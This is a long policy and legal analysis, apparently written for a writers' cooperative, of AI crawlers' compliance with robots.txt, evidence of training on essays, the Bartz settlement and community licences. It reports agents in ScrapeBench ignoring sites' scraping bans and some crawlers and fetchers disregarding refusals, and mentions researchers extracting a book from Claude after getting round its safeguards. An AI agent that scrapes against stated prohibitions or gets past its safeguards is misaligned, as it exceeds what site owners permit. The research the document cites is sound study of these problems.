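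A court might disregard a signal that a platform set by default, and such a signal is also poor evidence of what authors want. Thousands of identical lines from one platform record one company's decision, which it could reverse in its next update, so they can't show how many authors object to training. A missing opt-out is equally poor evidence of consent. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists, 59% of whom had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, three quarters of that group said they would probably use it. But of 293 artists' websites on Squarespace, which offers a single button for refusing AI crawlers, only 17% had it switched on. Some of the gap may exist because the survey recruited artists through professional networks, which may have attracted the more worried ones.

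Refusals in terms of service are rarer still. Lawenda estimates that fewer than one site in a thousand has one, based on a random sample of 8,000 sites per country that linked to a terms or legal page. Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the images they traced to the 50 largest hosts came from hosts whose terms forbid scraping, but nearly all of those terms ban scraping in general. Terms that also ban AI use accounted for only 3.2%. The cooperative's licence is so unusual that no developer has a business reason to write software that looks for others like it.

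Even if a developer's own crawler obeys a site's opt-out, the developer can still get the site's pages from Common Crawl, whose archive supplies most developers. Lists of sites taken from Common Crawl miss those that block its crawler, so Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry. Of the 7,787 that responded, 335 opted out, and only about half of those blocked Common Crawl. The others refused particular companies, or training in general, but still let Common Crawl copy their pages.

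### Which training crawlers obey

To test whether AI crawlers follow robots.txt, Liu and colleagues built two small websites. One site's file barred all crawlers with an asterisk rule, and the other's barred each AI crawler by name. They linked to both sites from their own pages and waited six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven complied, including Common Crawl's crawler and the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bytespider, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance, read the file and fetched the pages anyway. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, visited once without reading the file.

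This is encouraging about the crawlers that identify themselves, but the test had two weaknesses. First, the sites held nothing that a developer would badly want. Second, Liu and colleagues recognised crawlers by their declared names and network addresses, so they would have missed any disguised as browsers. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using this disguise on sites that had refused its declared crawlers, which Perplexity disputed.

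Bots also seem to comply less when instructions are stricter, as bots of all kinds did in an experiment with three versions of a robots.txt file. Some of the apparent noncompliance came from impostors using the names of crawlers that usually comply. If the cooperative finds "GPTBot" in its logs on a page it has closed, it should therefore compare the visitor's network address with the list OpenAI publishes before it complains.

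Server logs can't show whether developers obey some of the most useful signals. Google's search crawler still visits a site that disallows Google-Extended, and the site's owner can't tell whether Google kept the pages out of training. The cooperative's own line, `train-ai=n, search=y`, has the same drawback because it lets crawlers index the essays for search, and the company decides later, internally, whether to train on them. A simple "Disallow" expresses the cooperative's wishes less accurately, but anyone with the server log can see whether a crawler broke it.

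### Pages fetched for a user

AI assistants also fetch pages when somebody asks them a question. Developers don't normally use the fetched text for pretraining, but Liu and colleagues warn that it could end up in training data if a company trains on its users' conversation logs.

Developers disagree about whether robots.txt covers page fetches that users start. OpenAI says that because a person starts them, the rules "may not apply". Anthropic says that its bots respect the file and makes no exception for these fetches. xAI, which makes Grok, doesn't address the question in its documentation. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set out these positions in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* and tested them between September and November 2026. They asked each company's model, through its API, about pages on websites they controlled. Each page's address contained a tag for the service they were testing, so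 they could recognise its requests even when the fetcher concealed its name.

Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, and Chen and colleagues found no request for it that they could attribute to xAI. They conclude that OpenAI and xAI don't honour robots.txt. That is probably right, because a fetcher that never reads the file can obey it only if the company has a copy from another source. But the researchers' sites allowed every crawler, so they couldn't test whether any fetcher would obey a refusal.

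The result for OpenAI differs from an earlier one. When Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to visit their closed sites in November 2024, its fetcher read the file and stayed out. OpenAI may have changed its practice, or the fetcher for its developer interface may behave differently from the app's. Either way, a two-year-old test is weak evidence of what a company does now.

xAI's visits are also very hard to spot. Its fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser and sends a median of six requests per question, spread over more than a thousand networks. When Chen and colleagues checked 100 of these requests by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies. The cooperative could still test for such visits by borrowing their method. It would create a separate page for each assistant, put a random code on it, close it in robots.txt and ask the assistant for the code. A correct answer would show that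 the assistant had ignored the refusal, though it would reveal nothing about training.

Smaller operators comply less often. Liu and colleagues found 23 third-party crawlers used by apps in ChatGPT's store. One read and obeyed robots.txt, while 20 never requested it. TollBit found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land. TollBit brokers paid access to websites, so it gains if publishers stop trusting robots.txt.

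Some website owners no longer rely on robots.txt and instead block visitors at the server. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that 88% of the refusals these fetchers met came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow them. Of the sites that did disallow a fetcher, 62% served it the page anyway, so compliance depended on the fetcher. Server blocks are also hard to interpret. When researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's fetcher, servers refused them 180 pages. Anthropic's real fetcher then retrieved 77% of those pages, so many of the blocks were probably meant for impostors.

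People can also tell a general AI agent to scrape a site. *ScrapeBench* (2026) gave six agents tasks involving 1,626 websites that explicitly prohibit scraping. With a neutral instruction, Grok complied with the prohibition 11% of the time, and the other five almost never did. Adding a strong legal warning to the instruction raised compliance to about 86% for Claude and Gemini, but only to 14% for Alibaba's Qwen. Because agents rarely respect a site's rules unprompted, a small company that uses one to build its training set may collect the essays without anyone there knowing about the licence.

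### Refusals that arrive after the crawl

In one English-language subset of CommonPool, an image dataset built from Common Crawl, Lee and colleagues found 353,324 samples from hosts whose robots.txt now names Common Crawl's crawler. Of those samples, 88.8% came from hosts that block it completely. Common Crawl obeys such instructions, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added them after Common Crawl had archived their pages.

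Alternatively, Common Crawl may have archived a page on a site that allowed it to, without visiting the server that hosted the image. CommonPool's builders took image addresses from archived pages, which often show images stored on somebody else's server. Without the date of each refusal, nobody can tell how many refusals came late.

CommonPool contains links to images, so everyone who uses it downloads the images again, usually with a program that doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler. A host that refuses only named AI crawlers won't stop such a program. Owners of text have even less chance to refuse, because a developer that downloads a text dataset never sees the site's current robots.txt.

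Before training, developers can check whether sites have blocked AI crawlers since their pages were collected, and remove those pages. The developers of Apertus, an open language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, did this. They collected robots.txt files in January 2025 and removed the pages of sites that blocked AI crawlers, including pages crawled years before the block. Any developer could do the same, because robots.txt files are public and small.

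However, the method would miss the cooperative's current refusal, because the Apertus team looked for blocked crawlers and the cooperative's revised robots.txt blocks none. The cooperative should therefore block Common Crawl's crawler by name and repeat the "Content-Usage" line in the new group. A developer that accepts the licence could still collect the essays directly. The block would mainly hurt academic researchers who use Common Crawl's archive, and the cooperative could send them copies of the essays.

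#### What obedience costs

Some of the researchers behind Apertus have also measured how much performance a model loses when its developer respects opt-outs. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on web text with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. The difference in performance, which they called the "data compliance gap", was close to zero for general knowledge. In specialised fields such as biomedicine, models did worse when the training data excluded the major publishers.

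These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and more sites have refused crawlers since January 2025, so the gap for a leading developer today could be larger. Test scores also don't show whether the refusals changed the mix of viewpoints in the training text. Still, the result undercuts the claim that a developer can't obey robots.txt without making its models much worse. It also weakens the position of a group that hopes to bargain, because if a developer can drop every site that refuses and lose almost nothing on general knowledge, it can do without 12,000 essays.

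Blocking AI crawlers may hurt a publisher more than it hurts the developers who comply. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked the crawlers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The loss appeared in data on human browsing, so it wasn't only a drop in bot visits. The cooperative may depend less on new visitors than a news site does, but it should watch its traffic after it changes the file.

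### What developers have promised

The table compares what companies say about robots.txt with what researchers observed. The entries on training crawlers come from Liu and colleagues' work in 2024 and 2025. Most of the entries on user fetches come from Chen and colleagues in late 2026, but the Meta entry is from the earlier study.

| Company | Crawling for training | Fetching for a user |
|---|---|---|
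| OpenAI | Promises to obey, and did | Says the rules may not apply; never requested the file |
| Anthropic | Promises to obey, and did | Promises to obey; requested the file |
| Google | Promises to honour Google-Extended; outsiders can't check | Not tested |
| Meta | No stated policy found for its main crawler, which obeyed | Makes no promise, but obeyed in 2024 |
| ByteDance | No stated policy found; disobeyed | Not tested |
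| xAI | Not tested | No stated policy; no request for the file found |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made a more formal promise in 2025, when they signed the European Union's Code of Practice, including its copyright chapter. Meta refused to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it made no copyright commitments, and no leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Signing isn't a reliable guide to behaviour, since Meta's crawler obeyed robots.txt in the test even though Meta hadn't signed. The Code's promise about robots.txt concerns crawling for training, so OpenAI can sign it and still hold that the file doesn't govern visits on behalf of users.

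Some publishers that had blocked OpenAI's crawler later licensed their material to the company. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that removed an explicit restriction on the crawler between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers with announced licensing deals, such as Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. Some of the deals require ChatGPT to link to the publisher when it uses the publisher's material. But removing a block doesn't prove that there was a deal. The publisher Future removed its blocks in May 2024, and its chief executive said that August that it had no partnership with OpenAI.

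These deals show that a developer will negotiate for text it wants. But money and links don't restrict what the developer does for its other customers the way a surveillance ban would. No leading developer appears to have publicly accepted an ethical condition on its training text.

OpenAI and Anthropic may already meet the cooperative's condition that developers publish their values, because both publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. They wrote these documents for their own reasons, though, and have no obligation to the cooperative to keep them public.

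The cooperative could offer each company unpublished essays in return for signing an agreement that contains only that duty. The company already does what the agreement would require, so a refusal would suggest that it objects to being bound at all. A signature would give the cooperative its first evidence that a developer will accept an ethical condition in exchange for text, though it would not restrict surveillance.

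## Proving a breach and getting a remedy

A developer can break the cooperative's terms when it copies the essays or long afterwards. It might train on them before publishing its values, or meet every condition when it copies them and then sell the finished model for mass surveillance four years later. Evidence of unlicensed copying is in the developer's training data, while evidence of a forbidden sale is in a contract or on a customer's computers.

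In the case about copying, the cooperative can easily show that a developer had published no values by saving dated copies of the developer's website. Showing that the developer copied the essays at all is much harder.

### Records of the copying

The cooperative's server log lists each visitor's network address, the time and the pages fetched. If the log shows OpenAI's training crawler collecting 11,000 essays in an afternoon, from an address on OpenAI's published list, OpenAI could hardly deny having copied them, but it could still say it filtered them out before training. Hosting companies often delete logs after a few weeks, so the cooperative should keep its own copies. If a developer took the essays from Common Crawl, the log shows only Common Crawl's visit. Common Crawl's public index lists which essays it holds, but not who has used them.

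The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, providers must name the large public datasets they used and, for pages they crawled themselves, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. A site with 12,000 essays is much bigger than most, so the cooperative's domain would probably appear in an accurate list. But the list doesn't identify individual pages, and a provider that relied on Common Crawl can name that dataset without listing domains.

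California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and is less specific. It requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering twelve topics, according to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI sued to block the law on constitutional grounds, including freedom of speech. It also argues that information about its data is a trade secret, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) explains, although Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, PPC Land (2026) reported, and xAI appealed. Even if the law survives, the cooperative won't be able to tell from a high-level summary whether its essays are in a dataset.

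Another California bill, AB 412, would have let copyright owners ask developers whether their works were in the training data. Under the text in the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), an owner could have sent a developer the registration numbers of any number of works. The developer would have had 30 days to search its training data, using fingerprints that tolerate small changes, and return a list of matches. Each further day of delay would have been a separate violation worth at least $1,000, although the owner would have had to give the developer another 30 days to fix the violation before suing. The bill covered only works registered with the U.S. Copyright Office and exempted models trained entirely on free public datasets.

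Alajaji (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed AB 412, arguing that federal copyright law probably pre-empts it and that the many pending lawsuits show copyright owners already have powerful tools. The lawsuits are weaker evidence than she suggests, because they come mostly from well-known authors and large companies, while a little-known essayist may never learn enough to file one. *Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Hearing* (California Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) lists AB 412 among the bills the committee held back on 13 August, which stopped it for the session.

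That leaves discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), discovery in *Bartz v. Anthropic* uncovered the full scope of the alleged misconduct and enlarged the group of authors who could claim. But a plaintiff reaches discovery only if its complaint is plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss, and searching the data is expensive. In November 2024, lawyers for the New York Times and the Daily News said they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines it had provided, before OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their results. The cooperative's logs would probably be enough to reach discovery against a developer that crawled the site directly, but it would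 need evidence from the model against one that used an archive.

### Tests on the model itself

The most persuasive evidence is extraction, in which a tester gives the model the opening of a text and the model continues it almost word for word. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after getting round its safeguards. They extracted 4% from GPT-4.1. Models memorise text far more readily when it appears many times in the training data, as *Harry Potter* does through copies and quotations. A tester usually can't extract any passage from an essay that appears only once. Extracting one would show that the model learned the text from somewhere, though perhaps from a repost without the cooperative's notice.

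Membership inference tries to detect texts that the model cannot recite. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the essay:

average loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An unusually low loss suggests that the developer trained the model on the essay. However, a model can also predict clichés well without training on the essay, so stronger tests compare the loss with that of similar models trained without it.

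Researchers score these tests by how often a text from the training data looks more familiar to the model than one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues found that tests on models of up to 12 billion weights barely beat guessing in most settings. Some earlier tests that seemed to succeed had detected differences in date, because the texts from outside the training data were newer. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues ran a much stronger test, for which they trained many comparison models, and still scored below 0.7 under realistic conditions.

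Suppose the cooperative has a test that scores 0.7, and sets it to wrongly flag one unseen essay in a hundred. If the scores it gives essays follow a bell curve with the same spread for seen and unseen essays, the test will catch about six in a hundred of the essays the developer used. A flag on one essay therefore proves little. Across all 12,000 essays, though, the test would flag about 680 if the developer had used them and about 120 if it hadn't, a difference too large for chance to explain.

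This gives a group an advantage over a single author, but only if the group knows the false-alarm rate. To measure that rate, the cooperative needs essays that resemble the published ones but that it knows the developer never saw. It could choose some new essays at random and keep them private, but it can't do this for essays it has already published.

Planted marker texts solve the problem of comparison. The cooperative generates a thousand random strings, publishes one and keeps the others secret. If a model predicts the published string better than all 999 others, there is a one-in-a-thousand probability of that happening by chance. Johnny Wei and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to detect random strings in BLOOM's training data, but only those that occurred at least 90 times. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted artificial sentences in the training data of a smaller model. A hundred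 repetitions weren't enough to detect them, and a thousand repetitions of a long sequence gave a detection score of 0.75.

The cooperative has enough essays to repeat a marker often, but text extraction would probably remove a hidden string, and readers would notice gibberish in the body of an essay. An invented proverb that members include in several hundred essays would be more likely to survive. They would have to keep it secret, because a developer that learned of it could delete it.

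Most of these tests need the probabilities the model assigns to a given text, and companies that sell access to closed models often don't reveal them. So the cooperative might need a court order to run the test it hoped would justify the lawsuit.

### Who could see a forbidden use

None of these methods detects surveillance. If an agency uses a model through the developer's own service, the developer and any cloud company hosting the model may see the queries. If the agency runs the model on its own secure network, perhaps only the agency can see them. The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it once they have downloaded it. The people under surveillance are unlikely to know which model read their messages.

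The cooperative would therefore depend on employees who leak, journalists, and public records of government contracts, which may list a supplier but not what the software does. The yearly statement it could require through RSL would help, even though outsiders can't check it. An executive may hesitate to sign a false statement, and if the truth came out later, the cooperative could prove the lie more easily than reconstruct how an agency had used the model.

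### Who may sue

A party to a contract can sue for breach, so the cooperative could bring a contract claim itself. To sue for copyright infringement in the United States, a plaintiff must own an exclusive right in the work or be a beneficial owner, such as an author who sold the copyright in return for royalties. A platform that only has permission to display the essays can't sue for infringement.

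An association also can't sue in the United States merely because its members have authorised it to enforce the licence on their behalf. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner can't transfer the right to sue without also transferring an exclusive right under the copyright. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit held that the Copyright Act doesn't let American authors' associations sue over their members' copyrights. To let the association sue, each member should transfer a narrow exclusive right to it in writing, such as the right to reproduce the essays for AI training. Members would keep all their other rights but could no longer license training themselves.

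The owner of an American work must also register it with the Copyright Office before suing. Foreign works are exempt from this rule. For both American and foreign works, owners can generally get statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss, only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication.

#### What the cooperative would pay

The Copyright Office offers a group registration for short online works, which suits these essays. One application covers up to 50 texts of 50 to 17,500 words each, by the same author and published within three months of each other. The Office set the fee at $65 when it created the option in 2020.

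Suppose each of the 200 members has published 60 essays at an even pace over five years, or three a quarter. Each member would need 20 applications, one for each quarter, so the cooperative would file 4,000 applications and pay $260,000. Registering every essay separately, at the $45 fee for a single work by one author, would cost $540,000. If each member had published all 60 essays within three months, the cooperative would need only 400 applications and pay $26,000.

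Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the law firm Banner Witcoff. But the parts of a compilation count as one work, so a developer would argue that the website is a single compilation.

| How the court counts the essays | Minimum | Ordinary maximum | Maximum if wilful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 separate works | $9 million | $360 million | $1.8 billion |
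| One compilation | $750 | $30,000 | $150,000 |

The cooperative has a good reply, since different people wrote the essays and published each on its own page. But it would recover none of this if fair use covered the copying. It would also get no statutory damages for essays that a developer copied before registration, unless the cooperative registered them within three months of publication. If the developer copies them again for a new model, it will probably argue that this continues the old infringement, as the Ninth Circuit reasoned in *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel*, a 2008 case about clothing tags. Without statutory damages, the cooperative would have to prove actual loss on essays it gives away.

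The cooperative should therefore register new essays as they appear, which at the same pace would take 200 applications a quarter and cost $13,000. It should file each batch before the three months run out for the oldest essay in it. It can leave most of the older essays unregistered until it needs them for a lawsuit.

### What the Bartz settlement bought

*Bartz* shows how much copyright registration matters. Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files from two pirate libraries, but the final list of eligible works had only 482,460 entries. According to Publishers Weekly, many files were duplicates or weren't books, and many books weren't registered. Each book on the list needed a standard retail identifier and a timely registration. Some authors lost their share of the settlement because their publisher had never registered their books, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement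 Update* (2026).

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each work. The amount per work is four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.6 million. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by then. According to a calculation reproduced by Writer Beware, the payment for each claimed work is $3,127 after costs, and the author and publisher often split it equally. Appeals followed, two of them by law firms that wanted a share of the fees. The official settlement website nevertheless announced that first payments, of about 70% of each award, would go out in the week of 23 November.

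The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and all copies made from them within 30 days of final judgment. Anthropic must certify the destruction in writing. It keeps the books it bought and scanned, and it can keep pirated files for as long as another legal duty requires. About a hundred authors and publishers who left the settlement have sued Anthropic separately, so it may have to preserve some files as evidence.

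The settlement did not require Anthropic to change its models. In the agreement, Anthropic stated that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The authors gave up claims over copying and training up to 25 August 2025, but not over a model's output or later conduct. They granted no licence for future training.

Some authors asked the judge for more. One wanted Anthropic's models deleted. Others wanted new licensing schemes, credit to sources in Claude's answers, or an end to training on scanned books. The judge ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement and its remedies. The authors obtained money and the destruction of files, neither of which restricts what Anthropic's customers do with Claude or affects the values Anthropic trains it to have.

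The parties could have agreed to such a term, because a settlement can include promises that a judge would never impose. But a judge reviewing a class settlement approves or rejects it and doesn't add terms, so authors who want an ethical term have to negotiate for it. The cooperative would also have less leverage than the *Bartz* authors. At $3,000 each, its essays would bring in $36 million, but Anthropic was paying to settle piracy claims, and the cooperative has none.

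### What a court could do to a model

Damages don't change an existing model. An injunction can stop a developer from copying the essays again, as the Munich court's order against Suno did for six songs, but it mostly affects the next model. To get an injunction in the United States, a plaintiff must show irreparable harm that money can't compensate for, and the judge weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest (*eBay v. MercExchange*, 2006).

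Deleting a dataset doesn't change a trained model either, since the model no longer needs the data to run, but it does stop the developer from using that copy again. To obey a deletion order, a developer must know which source each of its files came from. Andrews, in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, treats the *Bartz* terms as a warning to companies that keep poor records of where their data came from.

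A court can order the destruction of infringing copies under the Copyright Act. If a model has memorised the essays, the cooperative could argue that the weights are such a copy. But the clearest American precedents for deleting models come from a regulator. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. The cooperative can't bring such a case itself, though it could complain to the Commission if a developer had deceived the public about its surveillance customers.

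Retraining a model is expensive, and a judge is unlikely to order a developer to do it over such a small part of the training data. The public would also lose a useful product for a while, which counts against an injunction.

Machine unlearning is meant to be a cheaper alternative. The developer trains the finished model a little further, so that it gets worse at predicting the unwanted text while staying good at everything else. A simple version adjusts the weights to minimise this quantity:

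loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

The number λ controls how strongly the developer trains the model to forget the essays. If λ is too small, the model retains them, and if λ is too large, the model becomes less capable overall.

Current methods don't reliably remove the text from a trained model. Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight of them in 2024 on news articles and *Harry Potter* books. Most made the model recite less of the text, but they often worsened its general performance and worked poorly for large removals or repeated requests. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that removal can also be superficial. Models treated with methods designed to protect their general ability still retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. When the researchers stored the weights with less precision, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

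Unlearning is mainly useful to the cooperative if a model reproduces its essays verbatim. The cooperative could then ask the developer to show that the model no longer does so, even after it is compressed. But the model can monitor people's messages just as well without the essays, so neither unlearning nor retraining addresses a breach of the surveillance ban.

The remedy for that breach has to come from a contract. A judge could order a developer to stop supplying the agency, but may hesitate if the cooperative can't show that the sale harmed it. A signed agreement can reduce this difficulty by fixing a sum the developer must pay for each forbidden sale. California courts generally enforce such a clause between businesses unless the sum was unreasonable when the businesses agreed to it. The cooperative would have to justify the sum, perhaps by the cost of investigating a breach and the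 members it expects to lose. A sum justified that way may be small compared with the value of the surveillance contract.

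## Bargaining over text as a community

A contract that sets a payment for each forbidden sale helps only if a developer signs it, and no developer needs 12,000 essays enough to accept a surveillance ban in return. Some communities hold material that developers want more. The best-documented example is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, which kept control of its recordings mainly by refusing to sell them and building its own models.

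### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a charity that has broadcast since 1990 and belongs to five iwi (tribes), according to RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster. Its main purpose is to revive the Māori language, which the government suppressed for decades. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how Te Hiku and a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, built an automatic transcription tool called Kaituhi.

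The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that the archive holds around 1,000 hours of recordings of Māori speakers, and that everyone whose material went into the models consented and kept ownership of it. By December 2024, Te Hiku's speech recognition was 92% accurate and outperformed similar attempts by large technology companies, according to a Time magazine report cited in Cleary's (2024) *Future-proofing te reo with data science*.

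Technology companies had tried to buy the rights to the data and the speech tool, but Te Hiku refused. Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* quotes Peter-Lucas Jones, now Te Hiku's chief executive, on companies whose predecessors in power had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation: "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

Te Hiku Media lets other people use its tools under what it calls Kaitiakitanga licences. Kaitiakitanga means guardianship. The licence for Rongo, its pronunciation app, makes Te Hiku the guardian of any recording a user chooses to share. Te Hiku promises to use the recordings only for purposes that fit its values and the revival of the language. Recordings that users don't share stay on their phones.

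The licence for Te Hiku's programming interface, which lets other software recognise Māori speech, is stricter. Kukutai (2024) reports in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that it bans surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. Applicants must sign a binding agreement before getting access. The licence for Kaituhi also forbids using it to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that ban, a company could run scraped recordings through Te Hiku's tool and train a rival tool on the transcripts.

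These terms resemble the behavioural-use clauses in a RAIL, but Te Hiku can turn applicants away and knows who has signed. One term bans anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles, which is nearly as vague as Crockford's ban on evil, though an applicant can ask Te Hiku what the ban covers before signing. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy, so Te Hiku relies heavily on the signed terms.

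Te Hiku has also worked under other people's conditions. The RNZ release lists four that apply to recordings supplied for Te Hiku's tools. Two of them bar anyone from profiting from access to the recordings or reusing them beyond what the parties agreed. Another requires the tools to be reviewed to check that they handle dialect better and transcribe accurately, especially names no longer in use. This gives suppliers of training material a say in how a model performs, which is unusual, although accuracy is much easier to test than values.

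Te Hiku's refusals did not keep Māori speech out of other companies' models. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, on about 1,400 hours of web audio labelled as Māori, more than Te Hiku's own archive of speakers contains. Te Hiku published an evaluation calling Whisper "another case study in Colonisation", according to Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*. Te Hiku did secure control over its own recordings and tools, along with a good alternative to the big companies' products.

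### CARE and the Nwulite Obodo licence

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over its use. Those who work with the data must show how they support Indigenous peoples' self-determination, and must put Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing first from collection to reuse. Te Hiku's licences contain similar ideas, but Kukutai traces them to tikanga, or tribal protocols, rather than to CARE.

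Copyright belongs to whoever wrote or recorded a work, and it expires, but under CARE a people has a claim to its stories even if an outsider recorded them long ago. The Library of Congress holds such recordings of the Passamaquoddy, a tribe in northeastern North America, made on wax cylinders in 1890. The tribe has attached labels to them that state its terms for access and use. Kukutai says the labels are not legally enforceable but help institutions that want to do the right thing. In September 2026, Creative Commons, which writes the best-known open licences, and Local Contexts, which manages the labels, issued joint recommendations on Indigenous collections, described in *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Data* (Vézina and Harris, 2026).

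The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence comes closer to enforceable terms. Researchers in Africa wrote it because ordinary open licences treat a student in Kisumu and a company in California alike. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that this equal treatment can let outsiders extract value from data that communities preserved under difficult conditions. Their tiered licence broadly gives easier terms to users in Africa and other developing countries, while others may have to give the community something in return.

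CIPIT's *NOODL* reports that Maseno University in Kenya used the licence in 2025 for datasets in Dholuo, the language of the Luo people. In January 2026 a Ugandan group released radio recordings under the same licence. Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) describes them as more than 350 short clips in English, for research and non-commercial use. The group plans further releases in Acholi, Lango and other local languages, which should give it much more leverage because developers can easily find English speech elsewhere.

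A Nigerian community, NaijaVoices, gets a similar result with a standard non-commercial licence. Its recordings in Ibọnọ and Obolo are free for academic, educational and personal use, but a company must ask the community for a waiver, according to NaijaVoices' *Everyday Interactions in Ibọnọ and Obolo Languages*. The community can then bargain over any term, including surveillance. These African licences mostly concern who benefits, though, rather than how a model behaves.

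### CC signals

In June 2025, Creative Commons launched CC signals, an attempt to give much larger groups a common set of demands. The organization's general counsel argued in the announcement that "a single preference, uniquely expressed, is inconsequential in the machine age." The steward of a collection would pick one of four signals, which Creative Commons defined as follows.

| Signal | What the developer must do |
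|---|---|
| Credit | Give appropriate credit, at least by citing the dataset |
| Credit + Direct Contribution | Also support the steward with money or in kind, according to use and means |
| Credit + Ecosystem Contribution | Also support the wider commons in the same way |
| Credit + Open | Also make the AI system open |

None of the signals covers surveillance or a model's values, and they all depend on developers choosing to comply. Creative Commons described the project as "defining manners for machines" and accepted that a signal might have no legal effect, particularly where the steward didn't hold the copyright. It pointed out that robots.txt had worked for years as a norm, and that people mostly follow Creative Commons licences without litigation.

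Many of the people Creative Commons consulted disagreed. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports direct and consistent feedback that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". The organisation considered rewriting its existing licences but decided against it, partly because people rely on them to mean the same thing everywhere. Anyone who adds restrictions to a Creative Commons licence can no longer present the work as CC-licensed, so the cooperative couldn't add its surveillance ban and keep that label.

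By November 2026 the project had become a standard contract for organisations that offer bulk access to their collections, for example through dataset downloads. Creative Commons' *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) names the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and the Munch Museum among the participants at a meeting with possible early adopters. A public test version is due in early 2027, more than a year after the original target. In an earlier outline, *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), Creative Commons cited the Nwulite Obodo licence as an influence and said that public-interest uses would be exempt from the conditions.

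Like a login, such a contract settles whether the developer agreed, but it doesn't bind a developer that scrapes the same pages without signing. Wikimedia can offer convenience and fresh data on a huge scale, which may be enough to persuade developers to sign. The cooperative can't offer much convenience, because a crawler can copy its whole site in an afternoon.

In 2019 the press reported that IBM had used CC-licensed photographs from Flickr in a dataset for facial recognition. Creative Commons answered that copyright is a poor tool for regulating surveillance, and Tumadóttir (2026) repeats that answer in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift*. She now asks when norms are enough and when people need enforceable conditions. Norms are unlikely to be enough for a ban on surveillance, since obeying it would mean giving up a paying customer whom outsiders may never hear about.

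### Collective licences and publisher deals

Collective licensing lets authors license their work to thousands of users without negotiating with each one. Songwriters founded ASCAP, an American licensing society, in 1914 because none of them could visit every restaurant that played their music. A user pays ASCAP one fee and may play anything in its catalogue.

Collective licensing is designed to collect money, and it can make it harder to refuse a licence on ethical grounds. A settlement with the American antitrust authorities requires ASCAP to license anyone who applies and pays a reasonable fee, because a society that controls most of a market could abuse its power. A society for AI training that grew large enough to bargain effectively might face a similar duty, and a surveillance company could then demand a licence.

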